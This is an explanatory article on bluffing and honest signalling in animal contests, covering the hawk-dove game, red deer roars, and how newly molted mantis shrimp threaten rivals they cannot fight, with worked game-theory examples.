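# Bluffing and honest signaling of resolve in animal contests

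## How animals settle contests, and why threats should not be believable

An animal contest is a dispute between two animals over something that only one of them can have, such as a burrow, a territory or a mate. Red deer stags compete in autumn, when a mature stag gathers a group of females and other stags try to take them. A challenger walks up and roars, and the holder roars back. If neither leaves, the two may walk side by side for a while, and if that doesn't settle the contest, they lock antlers and push. Often one of them leaves before their antlers touch.

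Fighting is dangerous enough that both animals can gain by avoiding it. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reported that on the Scottish island of Rhum, up to 6% of rutting stags are permanently injured each year, and about a quarter suffer some damage in each rut, including broken antlers. Small yearly risks also add up. If 4% of bull moose die in fights each year, a bull that ruts for ten years has roughly a one-in-three chance of dying that way. The winner can get hurt too, so both stags benefit if the one that would have lost leaves early. Stags seem to behave accordingly. *The logical stag* (Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues, 1979) found that they fight most often and most intensely where the potential benefits are high, and tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat.

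To avoid such a rival, a stag has to know something about it. It helps to know the rival's fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential and define as how likely it is to win an all-out fight. It also helps to know the rival's resolve, meaning how far it will escalate or persist before it gives up. Resolve depends partly on strength, but also on what the prize is worth to the animal. A bird that has explored a territory, settled its boundaries and built a nest there loses more by leaving than a newcomer does, so it may hold out against a stronger opponent.

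A threat display is a posture, movement, sound or color mark that makes rivals more likely to retreat, and it can misstate an animal's fighting ability or its resolve. A mane that makes a small animal look large overstates its fighting ability. A charge by an animal that would turn and run if its opponent stood still overstates its resolve. Both are bluffs, though the word implies no conscious intent. An animal's body puts some limit on how strong it can appear, but it is much less obvious what stops it from appearing determined.

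### The hawk-dove game

Biologists used to explain restraint in fighting as serving the good of the species. Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that animals rarely use dangerous weapons on their own kind because "it would militate against the survival of the species" (quoted in Maynard Smith's 1974 paper *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*). But a stag that fought all-out might take females from stags that held back and leave more offspring, so an explanation has to show how holding back benefits the individual.

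The British biologist John Maynard Smith and his co-author George Price, who was well versed in Cold War theories of deterrence, offered one in 1973. They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose payoff depends on what others choose, and introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a way of behaving that no rare alternative can outdo once nearly everyone follows it. The hawk-dove game is the standard illustration. (Many accounts place it in the 1973 article. As Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology*, that article in fact simulated a different set of strategies and favored "retaliator", which displays first and fights dangerously only if its opponent does.)

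Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set the game out like this. Two animals want a prize worth V. Each can escalate, which means fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or it can display, and retreat if the other escalates. An injury costs D. The units are expected offspring, so that a mate and a wound go on the same scale. Take V = 4 and D = 10. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are then:

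| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | (V − D)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Display** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If every animal displays, each averages 2, but a lone escalator gets 4 every time, so escalation spreads. It can't take over completely, because if every animal escalates, each averages −3 and a lone displayer does better with 0. The two actions are in balance when their average payoffs are equal. If animals escalate with probability p, the average payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p) for escalating and 2(1 − p) for displaying, which are equal at p = 0.4. In general, p = V/D.

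To count as an ESS, a strategy must earn more against itself than any alternative earns against it. If an alternative ties, the strategy must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Every strategy earns 1.2 against the 40% mix, so this second condition applies. The mix earns −1.2 against a pure escalator, which earns −3 against its own kind, and 2.8 against a pure displayer, which earns 2 against its own kind, so the mix is stable.

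When two animals follow this strategy, both escalate in only 16% of contests. This is a kind of limited war, but it doesn't arise for the good of the species, since the average payoff of 1.2 is well below the 2 that everyone would get if everyone displayed. The restraint also disappears when the value of the prize (V) exceeds the loss from injury (D), because the only stable strategy is then always to escalate. Something like this happens among newly emerged honeybee queens. At most one can inherit the colony, so the loser has no future to protect, and Leimar and McNamara cite observations that the queens fight to the death.

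Real opponents are rarely as alike as the game assumes, and a difference that both can see can settle a contest with less injury. Suppose the convention is that owners escalate and intruders retreat. An animal that follows it and is the owner half the time averages 2, with no injuries. A mutant that escalates in both roles gets 4 as owner and −3 as intruder, an average of 0.5, so the convention is stable. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Gilbert on the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon*, whose males occupy Californian hilltops where females come to mate. A male arriving at an occupied hilltop normally retreats when the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, kept each in darkness on its days off, and after two weeks released both on the same day. Each had been the owner, and they fought a long and damaging contest.

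Ownership itself may matter less than that result suggests. An early experiment on another butterfly, the speckled wood, seemed to show the same convention, but later field observations did not support this. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners probably win mainly because they are stronger or have more to gain. If so, the outcome depends mainly on fighting ability and resolve, which an opponent usually has to judge from a display.

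### Why a show of resolve should tell rivals nothing

Maynard Smith first studied resolve with a contest in which neither animal can get hurt. Two animals display at each other, and the one that keeps going longer wins a prize worth V. Competing takes only time and energy, which both animals spend until one gives up.

No fixed limit on how long an animal persists is stable. If every animal gives up at a cost of m, a mutant that waits slightly longer wins every contest, so m rises over time. Once m exceeds half the resource's value, V/2, the average contest costs more than it brings in, and a mutant that leaves immediately does better by getting nothing. The stable strategy is to quit at random, with persistence costs following the distribution p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V), which amounts to a constant chance of quitting at every moment. An opponent that has watched such an animal display for ten minutes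 therefore can't predict how much longer it will continue any better than it could at the start.

If the animals could signal how long they intended to continue, the signal would have to collapse, according to the following argument, which Maynard Smith and Parker repeated briefly two years later.

1. Suppose a certain display marks out animals that will persist for a long time, and that rivals retreat when they see it.
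2. An animal that intends to give up soon can perform the same display. If it does, it gets the prize without a contest, and leaves more offspring than an animal that shows its true intention.
3. The habit spreads until determined and half-hearted animals all perform the display, which no longer distinguishes them.
4. A receiver that ignores the display now loses no information, and wins some prizes that it would have handed to bluffers. Heeding the display dies out.

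If announcements settled contests, as Maynard Smith put it, every sensible contestant would claim that it "will go on for ever".

He also considered what would happen if lying were impossible, and concluded that truthful announcements wouldn't help either. An opponent can outlast any animal that announces a persistence time below V and choose its own time at random, as before, against any that announces more. An animal that announces less than V then always loses, and one that announces more does no better than if it had kept quiet. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares this to an auction in which a bidder who reveals a limit lets the other side bid slightly higher.

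By this argument, animals should display at constant intensity and reveal nothing about what they will do next. Some evidence fits. In a study of Siamese fighting fish that Maynard Smith cites, the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. In 1979 Peter Caryl reviewed the published data on threat displays in birds and found that few, if any, were followed by an attack more than half the time, and some predicted flight as well as they predicted attack. But researchers who revisited Caryl's conclusions in the early 2000s pointed out that threats do predict escalation, consistently if weakly. Hurd accepts both findings, but even a weak link is inconsistent with the argument that displays should reveal nothing.

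The second step of the early argument is weak because it assumes that a false display does the animal no harm, even though a rival might not retreat. Magnus Enquist later modeled this risk, showing that an animal that overstates its motivation may be attacked by an opponent that really is motivated. The early argument still establishes the narrower but important point that rivals have no reason to believe a display if giving it does an animal no harm and neither does being caught bluffing.

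### Manes, antlers and roars

Maynard Smith and Parker showed that signals of fighting ability are not automatically reliable, even though size is easier to see than resolve. They imagined a population in which the larger animal wins without a fight and animals of equal size play the hawk-dove mix, then added a mutant with a mane or ruff that makes it look one size class larger.

With the same figures as before (V = 4, D = 10), a mane raises an animal's average gain, provided the animal behaves cautiously and acts on its real size. Against an equal, an honest animal averages 1.2, while a maned one averages 2.8 because its opponent believes itself outclassed and retreats from any escalation. Against a larger animal, an honest one gets 0, while the maned one passes for an equal and averages 1.2. The maned animal never has to fight, because its opponent backs off whenever it escalates. This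 sort of bluffer can always invade when the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. If nothing checked the process, manes would keep growing relative to the animals' bodies.

The model assumes that only a fight exposes the bluff. A receiver that can tell hair from muscle could expose it without fighting, but selection favors such a receiver only under some conditions. It gains when it spots that an opponent that looks its equal is really weaker or stronger. It loses when it meets an opponent of its own true size whose mane is bigger or smaller than its own. Other animals settle that contest by appearance, but the discerning receiver treats it as an even match, so it gives up easy wins and gets into fights. If the two kinds of meeting are equally common, the discerning receiver spreads only when D is less than twice V. Where injuries are worse than that, a population can keep deferring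 to bigger manes even though its members could, in principle, see through them.

Biologists call a signal an index if the sender cannot fake it, which leaves the receiver with much less deception to detect. Deer antlers are a poor index, though they might seem an obvious one. Clutton-Brock found no consistent tendency for mature stags on Rhum to avoid rivals with larger antlers. Antlers also stay the same size throughout the rut while the stag wears itself out, so a stag that judged its rivals by their antlers would make many mistakes.

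Roaring is a more reliable signal, partly because fast roaring takes a lot of energy, so its rate follows the stag's condition. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* explains, in comparing stags with people, that a stag in poor shape can roar fast briefly but soon exhausts itself and has less energy left for whatever comes next. This energy limit fits the handicap principle, the disputed idea that signals are reliable because they are wasteful.

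The other reason is anatomical. The throat and mouth form a tube that strengthens certain frequencies in the voice, called formants. Larger stags have longer tubes, which produce lower formants. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues altered recorded roars so that the formants suggested callers of different sizes, and played them to stags. The stags paid more attention to the "larger" callers and roared back more. Pitch, which depends on the vocal folds and is unrelated to body size in adult stags, seems not to matter. In *Do Red Deer Stags Use Roar Fundamental Frequency to Assess Rivals?*, Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013) played eight stags the same roars at four different pitches, 32 trials in all, and found no reliable difference in the response. With only eight animals, the study could have missed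 a slight effect, but a strong one is unlikely.

Even this signal contains exaggeration. A roaring stag pulls its larynx down toward its breastbone, which lengthens its vocal tract and makes it sound bigger. *The descended larynx is not uniquely human* proposes that the movement serves this purpose. Fallow deer bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by 52% on average with every groan. Yet the lowest formants a buck can reach still track its body size, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*. The larynx can go no further than the breastbone, which is further away in a larger animal. The signal is therefore "unfakeable" only in the sense that larger males still sound larger when every male exaggerates as far as his body permits.

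### How many bluffs a receiver can bear

Plenty of threats have no such anatomical stop, and rivals heed them anyway. A simple sum shows why they might. A receiver that retreats from a threat gets 0. If it challenges and the sender was bluffing, it wins a prize worth V. If it challenges a genuine fighter, it loses C. Let b be the proportion of threats that are bluffs. On average a challenge then brings in

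bV − (1 − b)C,

which is greater than zero only if b > C/(V + C).

When the prize is small and the opponent dangerous, with V = 1 and C = 4, challenging is worthwhile only if more than 80% of threats are bluffs. A receiver that knew three in four threats were bluffs should still walk away, because it would lose 0.25 on average by challenging. If instead V = 4 and C = 1, the threshold drops to 20%, so challenging is worthwhile even when only a quarter of threats are bluffs. In short, animals respect threats that are easy to fake because challenging a real one can do them far more harm than the prize is worth.

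The sum leaves out a good deal. For one thing, it offers only retreat or an all-out challenge, when many animals can test a rival cheaply by stepping closer or giving it a push. If a test costs k and reveals the truth, it pays whenever b exceeds k/V. With V = 1 and k = 0.1 that is 10%, where the cruder choice gave 80%. Cheap tests ought to make life hard for bluffers, though not necessarily impossible. Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, modeled contests that go from display to light contact to fighting, where contact gives each male information about the other's actual fighting ability. Signals that were useless in a fight still evolved well beyond the size that would have been best without contests, although real weapons grew larger. (Contact wasn't all that cheap in their model. By default it cost 0.3, against a prize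 of 0.7.)

A receiver that exposes a neighbor's bluff may also collect the prize at later meetings. If the two meet six times and one challenge settles the matter for good, the threshold for V = 1 and C = 4 falls from 80% to 40%. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* makes the related point that animals living together can learn by trial and error the point at which another will carry out its threat, most readily when triggering the threat does little harm.

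Receivers also vary. A very strong animal has a low C and a desperate one a high V, so the same threat may turn back most rivals and provoke the rest, and a bluffer can't count on meeting the average receiver. The threshold is the highest proportion of bluffs that receivers would tolerate. The actual proportion depends on what senders stand to gain and lose, so a species with a threshold of 80% might have 5% bluffs, or none.

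### Honesty without motives

In this field, "honest" and "dishonest" describe signals, not the sender's character. Hurd calls a signal honest if it lets the receiver choose a response that suits the sender's actual state, which the receiver could not have known directly. A signal is deceptive if it draws out a response that benefits the sender but would have suited the receiver only if the sender had been in some other state. Neither definition can refer to what the animal wants or believes, because even a mane counts as a bluff.

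Under this definition, a signal can be honest even if it is sometimes wrong. Johnstone and Grafen (1993) argued in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* that stable signals need only be honest "on average", and that perfect honesty will almost never occur. Hurd compares this to a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit and anyone who spends a $20 bill gets $19 for it. People still accept the bills, and it is hard to say that anyone has been fooled.

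In some birds, about half of a sentry's alarm calls come when there is no predator, and the sentry eats the food that the others abandon. The flock takes cover anyway, presumably because ignoring a real alarm would be so much worse than losing a meal. Hurd and some others prefer to call such a signal ambiguous rather than deceptive, arguing that receivers shaped by selection are in effect gambling at known odds. That reasonably describes the receiver's position, but a call given with a hawk overhead still differs from one given without, and the word "bluff" marks that difference.

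It also means nobody can identify a bluff from the display alone. A researcher has to measure the sender's fighting ability or resolve separately and then check how often the sender overstated it.

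## Mantis shrimp that threaten when they cannot fight

That measurement is unusually easy in mantis shrimp, because they lose nearly all their fighting ability for a few days each time they molt. Mantis shrimp, or stomatopods, are predatory marine crustaceans. Most research on their bluffing concerns *Neogonodactylus bredini* (*Gonodactylus bredini* in older papers), which is about two inches long and lives in holes in coral rubble on the Atlantic coast of Panama.

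The mantis shrimp needs its cavity to hide from predators, eat, mate and brood eggs. It can't easily enlarge a hole in coral, and it can only defend an entrance that fits its body closely, so as it grows it has to move, usually into a cavity that is already occupied. *The Behavior and Energetics of Ritualized Weapon Use in Mantis Shrimp (Stomatopoda)* (Green, 2018) describes the supply of burrows as the main limit on population size. Roy Caldwell, a biologist who did much of this research, has seen as many as 22 mantis shrimp in a single rock.

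Fights over these cavities can be fatal. The mantis shrimp strikes with a pair of enlarged limbs kept folded under the front of its body. Before a strike, a muscle compresses part of the limb's hard outer skeleton, which stores energy like a spring while a latch holds the limb still. When the latch releases, the limb swings out and hits hard enough to crack a snail shell, with a force that can exceed a thousand times the animal's body weight.

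To grow, a crustacean has to shed this outer skeleton, and the new one is soft at first. A newly molted mantis shrimp stays soft for four to ten days. Since its skeleton serves as armor, spring and hammer, it cannot strike or safely take a blow while soft.

In the main threat display, the meral spread, a resident leans out of its cavity and spreads its striking limbs to the sides, exposing a colored patch on each called the meral spot. Green points out that an animal cannot strike from this posture. Even a hard-shelled resident would first have to bring its limbs back in, so during the display it is no more able to strike than a soft-shelled one.

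### Soft residents display the most

Rick Steger and Caldwell described the bluff in 1983, in *Intraspecific Deception by Bluffing*. They let a mantis shrimp settle into a cavity in a 30 cm arena and then added a hard-shelled intruder. The figures here come from a student's summary of the experiment, Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*. Residents between molts tended to attack, and gave the meral spread in only 4 of 19 trials. Newly molted residents, whose shells were still soft, gave it in 15 of 17, and always fled if the intruder called the bluff. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 experiments.

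A soft resident is about four times as likely to display as a hard one (88% against 21%), so a display is, if anything, a sign of weakness. An intruder may still do well to heed it, because most residents are hard at any given time. If one in ten were soft, then out of 1,000 residents, 88 of the 100 soft ones would display, as would about 189 of the 900 hard ones, making 32% of displays bluffs. By the threshold C/(V + C), challenging would then be worthwhile only if the harm from meeting a real fighter (C) were less than about half the value of the cavity (V), which seems unlikely when the opponent can kill. If C were four times V, challenging would be worthwhile only if about half of all residents were soft at once.

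The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the display rates come from a laboratory arena. But the calculation shows how a display can deter intruders even though weak animals use it most, provided animals are weak only briefly.

### When a bluff is worth trying

Eldridge Adams, who began studying the species as Caldwell's graduate student, watched hundreds of confrontations, according to the University of Rochester. In 1990 Adams and Caldwell published *Deceptive Communication in Asymmetric Fights of the Stomatopod Crustacean Gonodactylus bredini*, which compared how residents dealt with smaller and larger intruders.

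Newly molted residents bluffed when the intruder was smaller, and so more likely to back down. They tended to flee when the intruder was larger or responded to a bluff by escalating.

Soft residents that threatened were more likely to keep their cavities, and less likely to get hurt, than those that neither threatened nor fled. Some of this advantage may come from choosing to threaten smaller intruders, which are probably easier to keep out whether or not the resident displays. The fairest comparison is between residents that did and didn't bluff against intruders of the same relative size.

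It is easy to see why a soft resident would try a bluff before running. If the bluff works, it keeps a home that it would otherwise have lost, and it avoids going out among predators without armor. If the bluff fails, it can still flee, and is then not much worse off than if it had fled immediately. The danger is that the intruder's first blow lands before it gets away. Adams told the University of Rochester that bluffing animals "would be readily killed in a fight". That danger is greater with a larger intruder, which is more likely to escalate, so the residents' caution about size makes sense. (Adams later worked with the mathematician Michael Mesterton-Gibbons on a model in which the weakest animals can go on bluffing without destroying the signal.)

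### Memory for past opponents

Learning could limit bluffing. A receiver that has caught one bluffer could challenge the next animal that threatens it, so each exposed bluff would make bluffing less effective. A bluffer that lost its home could also stop bluffing. Either kind of learning would require memory of past contests, and mantis shrimp do remember their opponents.

Caldwell demonstrated this in 1979 with a related species, *Neogonodactylus festae*. Each intruder lost a fight to a resident of its own size and sex, then fifteen minutes later found an unoccupied cavity containing one of three kinds of water. When the water had never held a mantis shrimp, intruders entered within a minute or two. When it smelled of a stranger, half entered within four minutes and all within thirteen, often with their armored tails first. When it smelled of the resident that had beaten them, only 41% entered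 during the 15-minute test, and most approached, sampled the odor and fled.

Those intruders might have been telling familiar animals from unfamiliar ones rather than recognizing individuals, so in 1985 Caldwell gave each intruder two opponents, one slightly larger that could hold its cavity and one much smaller that the intruder could evict. Later, the intruders took a median of 19 seconds to enter an empty cavity that smelled of the animal they had evicted, and 324 seconds when it smelled of the one that had kept them out. They made no such distinction between large and small strangers, so they weren't just smelling size. *Learning in Stomatopod Crustaceans* reports that mantis shrimp also use sight to learn the identities of rivals and mates.

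The animals therefore learn which individuals beat them and which they can beat. Learning to distrust threats in general might serve them badly. A soft resident hardens within ten days, and the next animal to threaten the intruder will probably be hard already. If a third of threats are bluffs, catching one bluffer is little evidence about the next threat, and an intruder that distrusted all threats afterward would soon challenge a dangerous opponent. Natural selection may have set how easily threats deter intruders, with single encounters barely changing it. Frequent bluffing could still make threats less effective over many generations.

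Memory may help the bluffer. In the laboratory, *N. bredini* treats a known opponent differently for about four weeks, longer than the soft period. An intruder that lost to a hard resident could therefore still avoid that resident after it molts. Caldwell's 1986 chapter, *The Deceptive Use of Reputation by Stomatopods*, described residents giving extra meral spreads in the days before a molt, when they could still fight. They seem to be building a reputation that will protect them once they are soft. This would work only on neighbors that can recognize them, so it would work best in a crowded rock. The extra displays could also have a simpler cause, such as a change in temperament as the molt approaches. If reputation matters, a soft resident should fare better against neighbors it has threatened than against strangers of the same size.

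The other open question is whether an intruder can smell that a resident has just molted. If it can, a bluff should rarely work at close range. *N. bredini* can smell whether another animal is male or female, but Caldwell found that males cannot smell whether a female is ready to breed. Around the full moon, a male usually lets a visiting female into his cavity. Females that are ready to breed evict their hosts 15% of the time, and females that aren't do so 33% of the time. A male that could smell the difference would presumably turn away more of the females that aren't ready. So odor can reveal an animal's sex without revealing its condition, and a newly molted resident would need its odor not to reveal the molt.

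### Could the display be a reflex?

The meral spread may be just a defensive reflex. All stomatopods direct a version of it at predators, more dramatic than the one they show rivals, and some use another version in courtship. A soft animal is in more danger than a hard one, so perhaps it spreads its limbs at anything that approaches. That would explain the 15 displays in 17 trials.

Adams and Caldwell found that soft, newly molted residents display at smaller intruders. If fear alone drove the display, they should display most at the largest ones. A more flexible reflex could still explain this pattern if a mild threat made the animal display and a severe one made it run. It would less easily explain why residents also display more before a molt, when they still have their armor and weapons.

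A flexible reflex might produce the display, but the display would still be a bluff, because the word doesn't imply intent. The claim that it is a bluff would fail if intruders withdrew for a reason unrelated to the display, such as finding the entrance blocked.

Franklin, Marshall and Lewis (2016), in *Multimodal signals*, tested this in Belize with another species, *N. oerstedii*, whose meral spots look purple to people and reflect ultraviolet light. They painted some residents' spots with sunscreen under a layer of glue and nail varnish, which removed most of the ultraviolet. They also dipped some intruders' antennae in fresh water, which temporarily removed their sense of smell. Of the 40 pairs, 30 interacted, leaving six to nine in each of the four combinations of treatments.

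Intruders that couldn't smell approached an occupied refuge sooner and were less aggressive once there. Intruders behaved aggressively more often when paint blocked the ultraviolet from the resident's spots, which suggests that the normal color helps deter opponents. However, the paint also made the spots brighter in visible light, and the comparison animals had no paint. Franklin and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to ultraviolet, visible brightness or both. The groups are small, but the result would be hard to explain if intruders were responding only to a blocked entrance.

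### What an intruder can read from the limbs

A meral spread might still carry honest information among hard-shelled animals. In the same study, the brightness of the spot in 29 animals varied with sex and habitat but only weakly with body length, so it is a poor guide to size. It may be a better guide to weapon performance. Franklin, Donatelli and colleagues (2019) found that animals with darker spots struck with more impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts.

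Limb size is much less informative. Green measured three parts of the limb that are visible during the display and help power the strike in *N. bredini*. The best predictor of the three accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in maximum strike force.

Neither result suggests a way for an intruder to reliably detect a bluff. The biggest difference in fighting ability is between an animal that can strike and one that can't, and a limb doesn't shrink when its shell is soft. A dark spot would mislead an intruder about a soft resident unless the color also changed at the molt.

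### Settling a contest by exchanging blows

When both animals have hard shells, the display rarely settles the contest. Green staged 34 contests between animals of the same sex and nearly the same length, expecting most to end before anyone struck, but 33 of them led to strikes, including 17 of the 18 in which an animal had displayed. The display was at least an accurate warning of a fight. About a third of the contests began with a punch, without warning, according to Science News' *How mantis shrimps spar* (2015).

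Displays probably deter opponents more often than these contests suggest. Green excluded trials in which only one animal interacted with the other, so the count may omit some intruders that saw a threat and kept their distance. The animals were also closely matched, whereas soft residents bluff mostly at smaller opponents.

The punching injured few animals. An animal about to be hit curls up so that its telson, the armored plate at the end of its tail, shields its body. Of 227 strikes, 214 landed on the telson. The plate's material absorbs about 69% of a strike's energy, and curling up behind it raises the figure to around 90%, according to UC Santa Barbara. The animals may also hold back. *Behavior and morphology combine to influence energy dissipation in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)* cites an earlier finding that they hit relatively smaller opponents more slowly and with less energy.

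Winners landed about one more strike per contest than losers on average, but they didn't hit harder. Green calls the exchange "telson sparring" and suggests that it may show an opponent how persistent or fit an animal is. It may also reveal size, since the energy that bounces back from a struck telson depends on the size of the animal being hit.

In *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, Green and Patek (2018) also asked whether a losing animal assesses its opponent or persists until it reaches its own limit. When they paired animals at random, contests were shorter if the eventual winner was heavier. The winner's weight would not matter if losers fought to a fixed limit and winners had no effect on how fast they reached it. A heavy winner might wear its opponent down faster, but the order of events pointed to assessment. Contests went from watching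 and approaching to displaying or sniffing, then to sparring, and rarely went back a stage. Sparring was also more common between animals of similar length, which need a closer comparison. Intruders also assess the burrow, according to Green's research page at UC Santa Barbara, so its value may affect how far they escalate.

A soft, newly molted resident can't return a punch and has no hard plate to block one, so a single punch would expose its bluff. An intruder could catch every bluffer by punching every resident that threatened it.

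Getting close enough to do that is risky, however. The resident can watch the intruder cross open ground, while the intruder can see little inside the cavity. A hard resident has a strong advantage. In Green and Patek's randomly matched contests, an intruder had to outweigh the resident by about half an average animal's weight to have an even chance of winning (about a tenth among animals of similar length). A badly aimed strike can also injure the animal that throws it. The meral spread works at a distance, and a soft resident has to persuade the intruder to leave before it comes within reach.

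## Models in which weak animals bluff and threats still work

A soft-shelled resident can keep its cavity by bluffing only as long as most intruders don't test it. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Bluffing in a Class of Extensive Form Games*, Gardner and Morris (1991) write that after Maynard Smith's argument, theorists usually predicted that no stable strategy would include bluffing.

Mantis shrimp looked like a counterexample, and two pairs of researchers modeled their contests to see how bluffing could last. In 2024 a third group modeled how large a misleading signal can grow. All three models concern bluffs about strength, which the opponent cannot see directly. They differ mainly in which animals a threat leaves worse off, and when.

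### Betting on the resident's condition

The economist Roy Gardner and the biologist Molly Morris published the first model in 1989. *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems* (Noble 1998) describes it as a contest between a resident and an intruder over a cavity. Intruders are always strong, and residents know it. A resident may be strong or weak, and the intruder can't tell which. The resident moves first. It can flee, which gives the intruder the cavity, or display, after which the intruder either fights or leaves. The outcome depends on the value of the cavity (V), the penalty for losing a fight (C) and the penalty for bluffing (S).

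Some made-up numbers show how the two animals' choices depend on each other. Suppose that 30% of residents are weak, that losing a fight costs 4, and that a bluff costs a weak resident 0.2 whether or not it works. An intruder that attacks a weak resident always wins, and gains V. Against a strong resident it has an even chance, so it averages (V − C)/2. Attacking a resident that displays is then worthwhile only if the proportion of displays that are bluffs exceeds

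(C − V)/(C + V).

This is the same kind of threshold as before, but lower, because the intruder now sometimes beats a genuine fighter.

If the cavity is worth 1, the threshold is 60%. Even if every weak resident bluffed, only 30% of displays would be bluffs, so they can all bluff and every intruder should still leave.

If the cavity is worth 3, the threshold falls to about 14%. Intruders would always attack if every weak resident bluffed, and the bluffers would lose, but if none bluffed, intruders would always leave and a bluffer would keep its cavity. At equilibrium, 39% of weak residents bluff and intruders attack 40% of displays. A bluffer then averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 = 0, the same as it would get by fleeing.

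Bluffing becomes rarer as the cavity becomes more valuable. A better cavity gives a bluffer more to gain, but it also gives an intruder more to gain by attacking. In *The Evolution of Bluffing in Animal Contests*, an unpublished conference version of the model, Gardner, Morris and Walton (1987) reported that when residents know more than intruders do, all weak residents bluff if V is low relative to C, and fewer do as V/C rises.

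The bluff also depends on the intruder's ignorance, since an intruder that could always recognize a soft shell would attack every soft resident. Even a little knowledge can be enough to stop bluffing. If the cavity has a value of 1 and intruders leave unless they see through the bluff, bluffing no longer benefits residents once intruders see through 16% of bluffs, because losing a fight harms a resident much more than keeping the cavity benefits it.

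A bluffer loses much less if it can escape when challenged. If it loses 0.5 instead of 4 when a bluff fails, bluffing is worthwhile until intruders detect 53% of bluffs. In the laboratory, soft mantis shrimp fled when intruders challenged their bluffs, so bluffing might persist even if an intruder can sometimes smell that a resident has just molted.

Whether a mixture of bluffing and fleeing would last is less clear. According to Noble, the 1989 model has no ESS when C and S are both low relative to V, and the population cycles instead. When bluffs are rare, intruders leave, so bluffing succeeds and spreads. Intruders that attack then have more offspring, bluffers start losing, and bluffing declines until leaving is the better choice again. The 1987 version, by contrast, reported a unique ESS.

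The balance might not hold because it may fail the stability condition in the definition of an ESS. In the hawk-dove game, an animal that escalated too often did badly once it met others like itself, which pushed the population back toward the stable mix. Here a resident meets only intruders. At the point of balance, bluffing and fleeing work equally well against those intruders, so a resident that bluffs more than its neighbors does no worse than they do. Selection does not act against the extra bluffing until the intruders have changed. If real populations behave this way, two surveys of the same species at different times could find very different amounts of bluffing, and neither would refute the model.

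A better test would change the value of the cavity while keeping the danger of a fight the same. If weak residents bluffed more as the cavity became more valuable, that would count against the model. The model already fits mantis shrimp imperfectly. In the model, every intruder is strong, whereas Adams and Caldwell found that soft residents direct their threats at smaller intruders. A strong resident in the model also cannot fight without displaying first, but most of the hard-shelled residents in the 1983 experiment did not display.

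### Why the middle stays silent

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's 1995 model lets both animals vary in strength. They summarize it in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998), where they ask why the other animals don't all threaten too if the weakest can do so profitably.

1. A resident and an intruder meet. Each can have any strength from the lowest in the population to the highest, and knows only its own.
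2. The resident threatens or stays silent.
3. The intruder attacks or flees. If it flees, the resident keeps the cavity.
4. If the intruder attacks, the stronger animal wins. Both pay a combat cost, which has a fixed part and a part that rises with the animal's weakness.
5. If the resident threatened and the intruder is stronger, the resident pays an additional threat cost.

The threat cost is a vulnerability cost, meaning the added risk of injury from giving a display. A mantis shrimp giving a meral spread is poorly positioned to withstand a blow, but the posture does it no harm if nobody attacks.

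Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons found that this game always has an ESS at which the strongest and the weakest residents threaten and those in between do not. An illustration shows why. Let the cavity be worth 10 and the threat cost be 6. A fight costs a weak resident 4, a middling one 3 and a strong one 2. Of every ten intruders, the strongest six attack a silent resident, but only the strongest three attack one that threatens. The weak resident loses to all six attackers. The middling one beats the three that a threat would have driven off and loses to the other three. The strong one beats them all. The average payoffs are then:

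| Resident | Stays silent | Threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| **Middling** | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| **Strong** | 8.8 | 9.4 |

In each case a threat drives off three intruders. The weak resident would have lost its cavity to any of them, so it gains a great deal from the threat. The middling resident would have beaten them anyway, so it gains only by avoiding three fights, and the three intruders that still attack can hurt it more because it threatened. The strong resident also gains only by avoiding fights, but it never suffers the extra harm from threatening because no intruder can beat it.

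Weak animals are thus the most likely to suffer for threatening, but they threaten anyway because they cannot keep the cavity otherwise. American Scientist describes the model as essentially an instance of the handicap principle that also accounts for the benefits of a signal, which can be greatest for the weak. Earlier discussions neglected these benefits and concentrated on the costs, which also fall hardest on the weak.

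According to the University of Rochester, Adams compared the contest to draw poker because each player knows its own hand but not the other's, and raising the stakes is sometimes the best play with a weak hand. The same is true in the simplified poker that John von Neumann analyzed in the 1940s, where the player who opens should bet on the best and worst hands and check with the middling ones. Betting makes sense with the worst hands because they can win only if the other player folds, whereas a middling hand can win without a bet.

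### How often can the threats be bluffs?

In the table, the intruders' behavior is fixed, but intruders have more reason to attack when more weak residents threaten. The population is stable only when neither residents nor intruders can do better by changing their behavior.

An example shows where that might happen. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the cavity is worth 1, strengths are spread evenly through the population, and the threat cost is 0.7. A fight costs the strongest animal 0.5 and the weakest 0.7, with the others in between. At equilibrium, about the weakest 12% and the strongest 9% of residents threaten. The strongest 42% of intruders attack a silent resident, but only the strongest 30% attack one that threatens.

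About 56% of threats are then bluffs, yet most intruders heed them. If an intruder of average strength attacked every resident that threatened, it would win 56% of the time. But each fight would reduce its payoff by 0.6, even against a bluffer, so it would lose 0.04 on average. A threat can therefore work even when it is more likely to come from a weak animal than a strong one, provided that beating a weak animal also reduces the winner's payoff.

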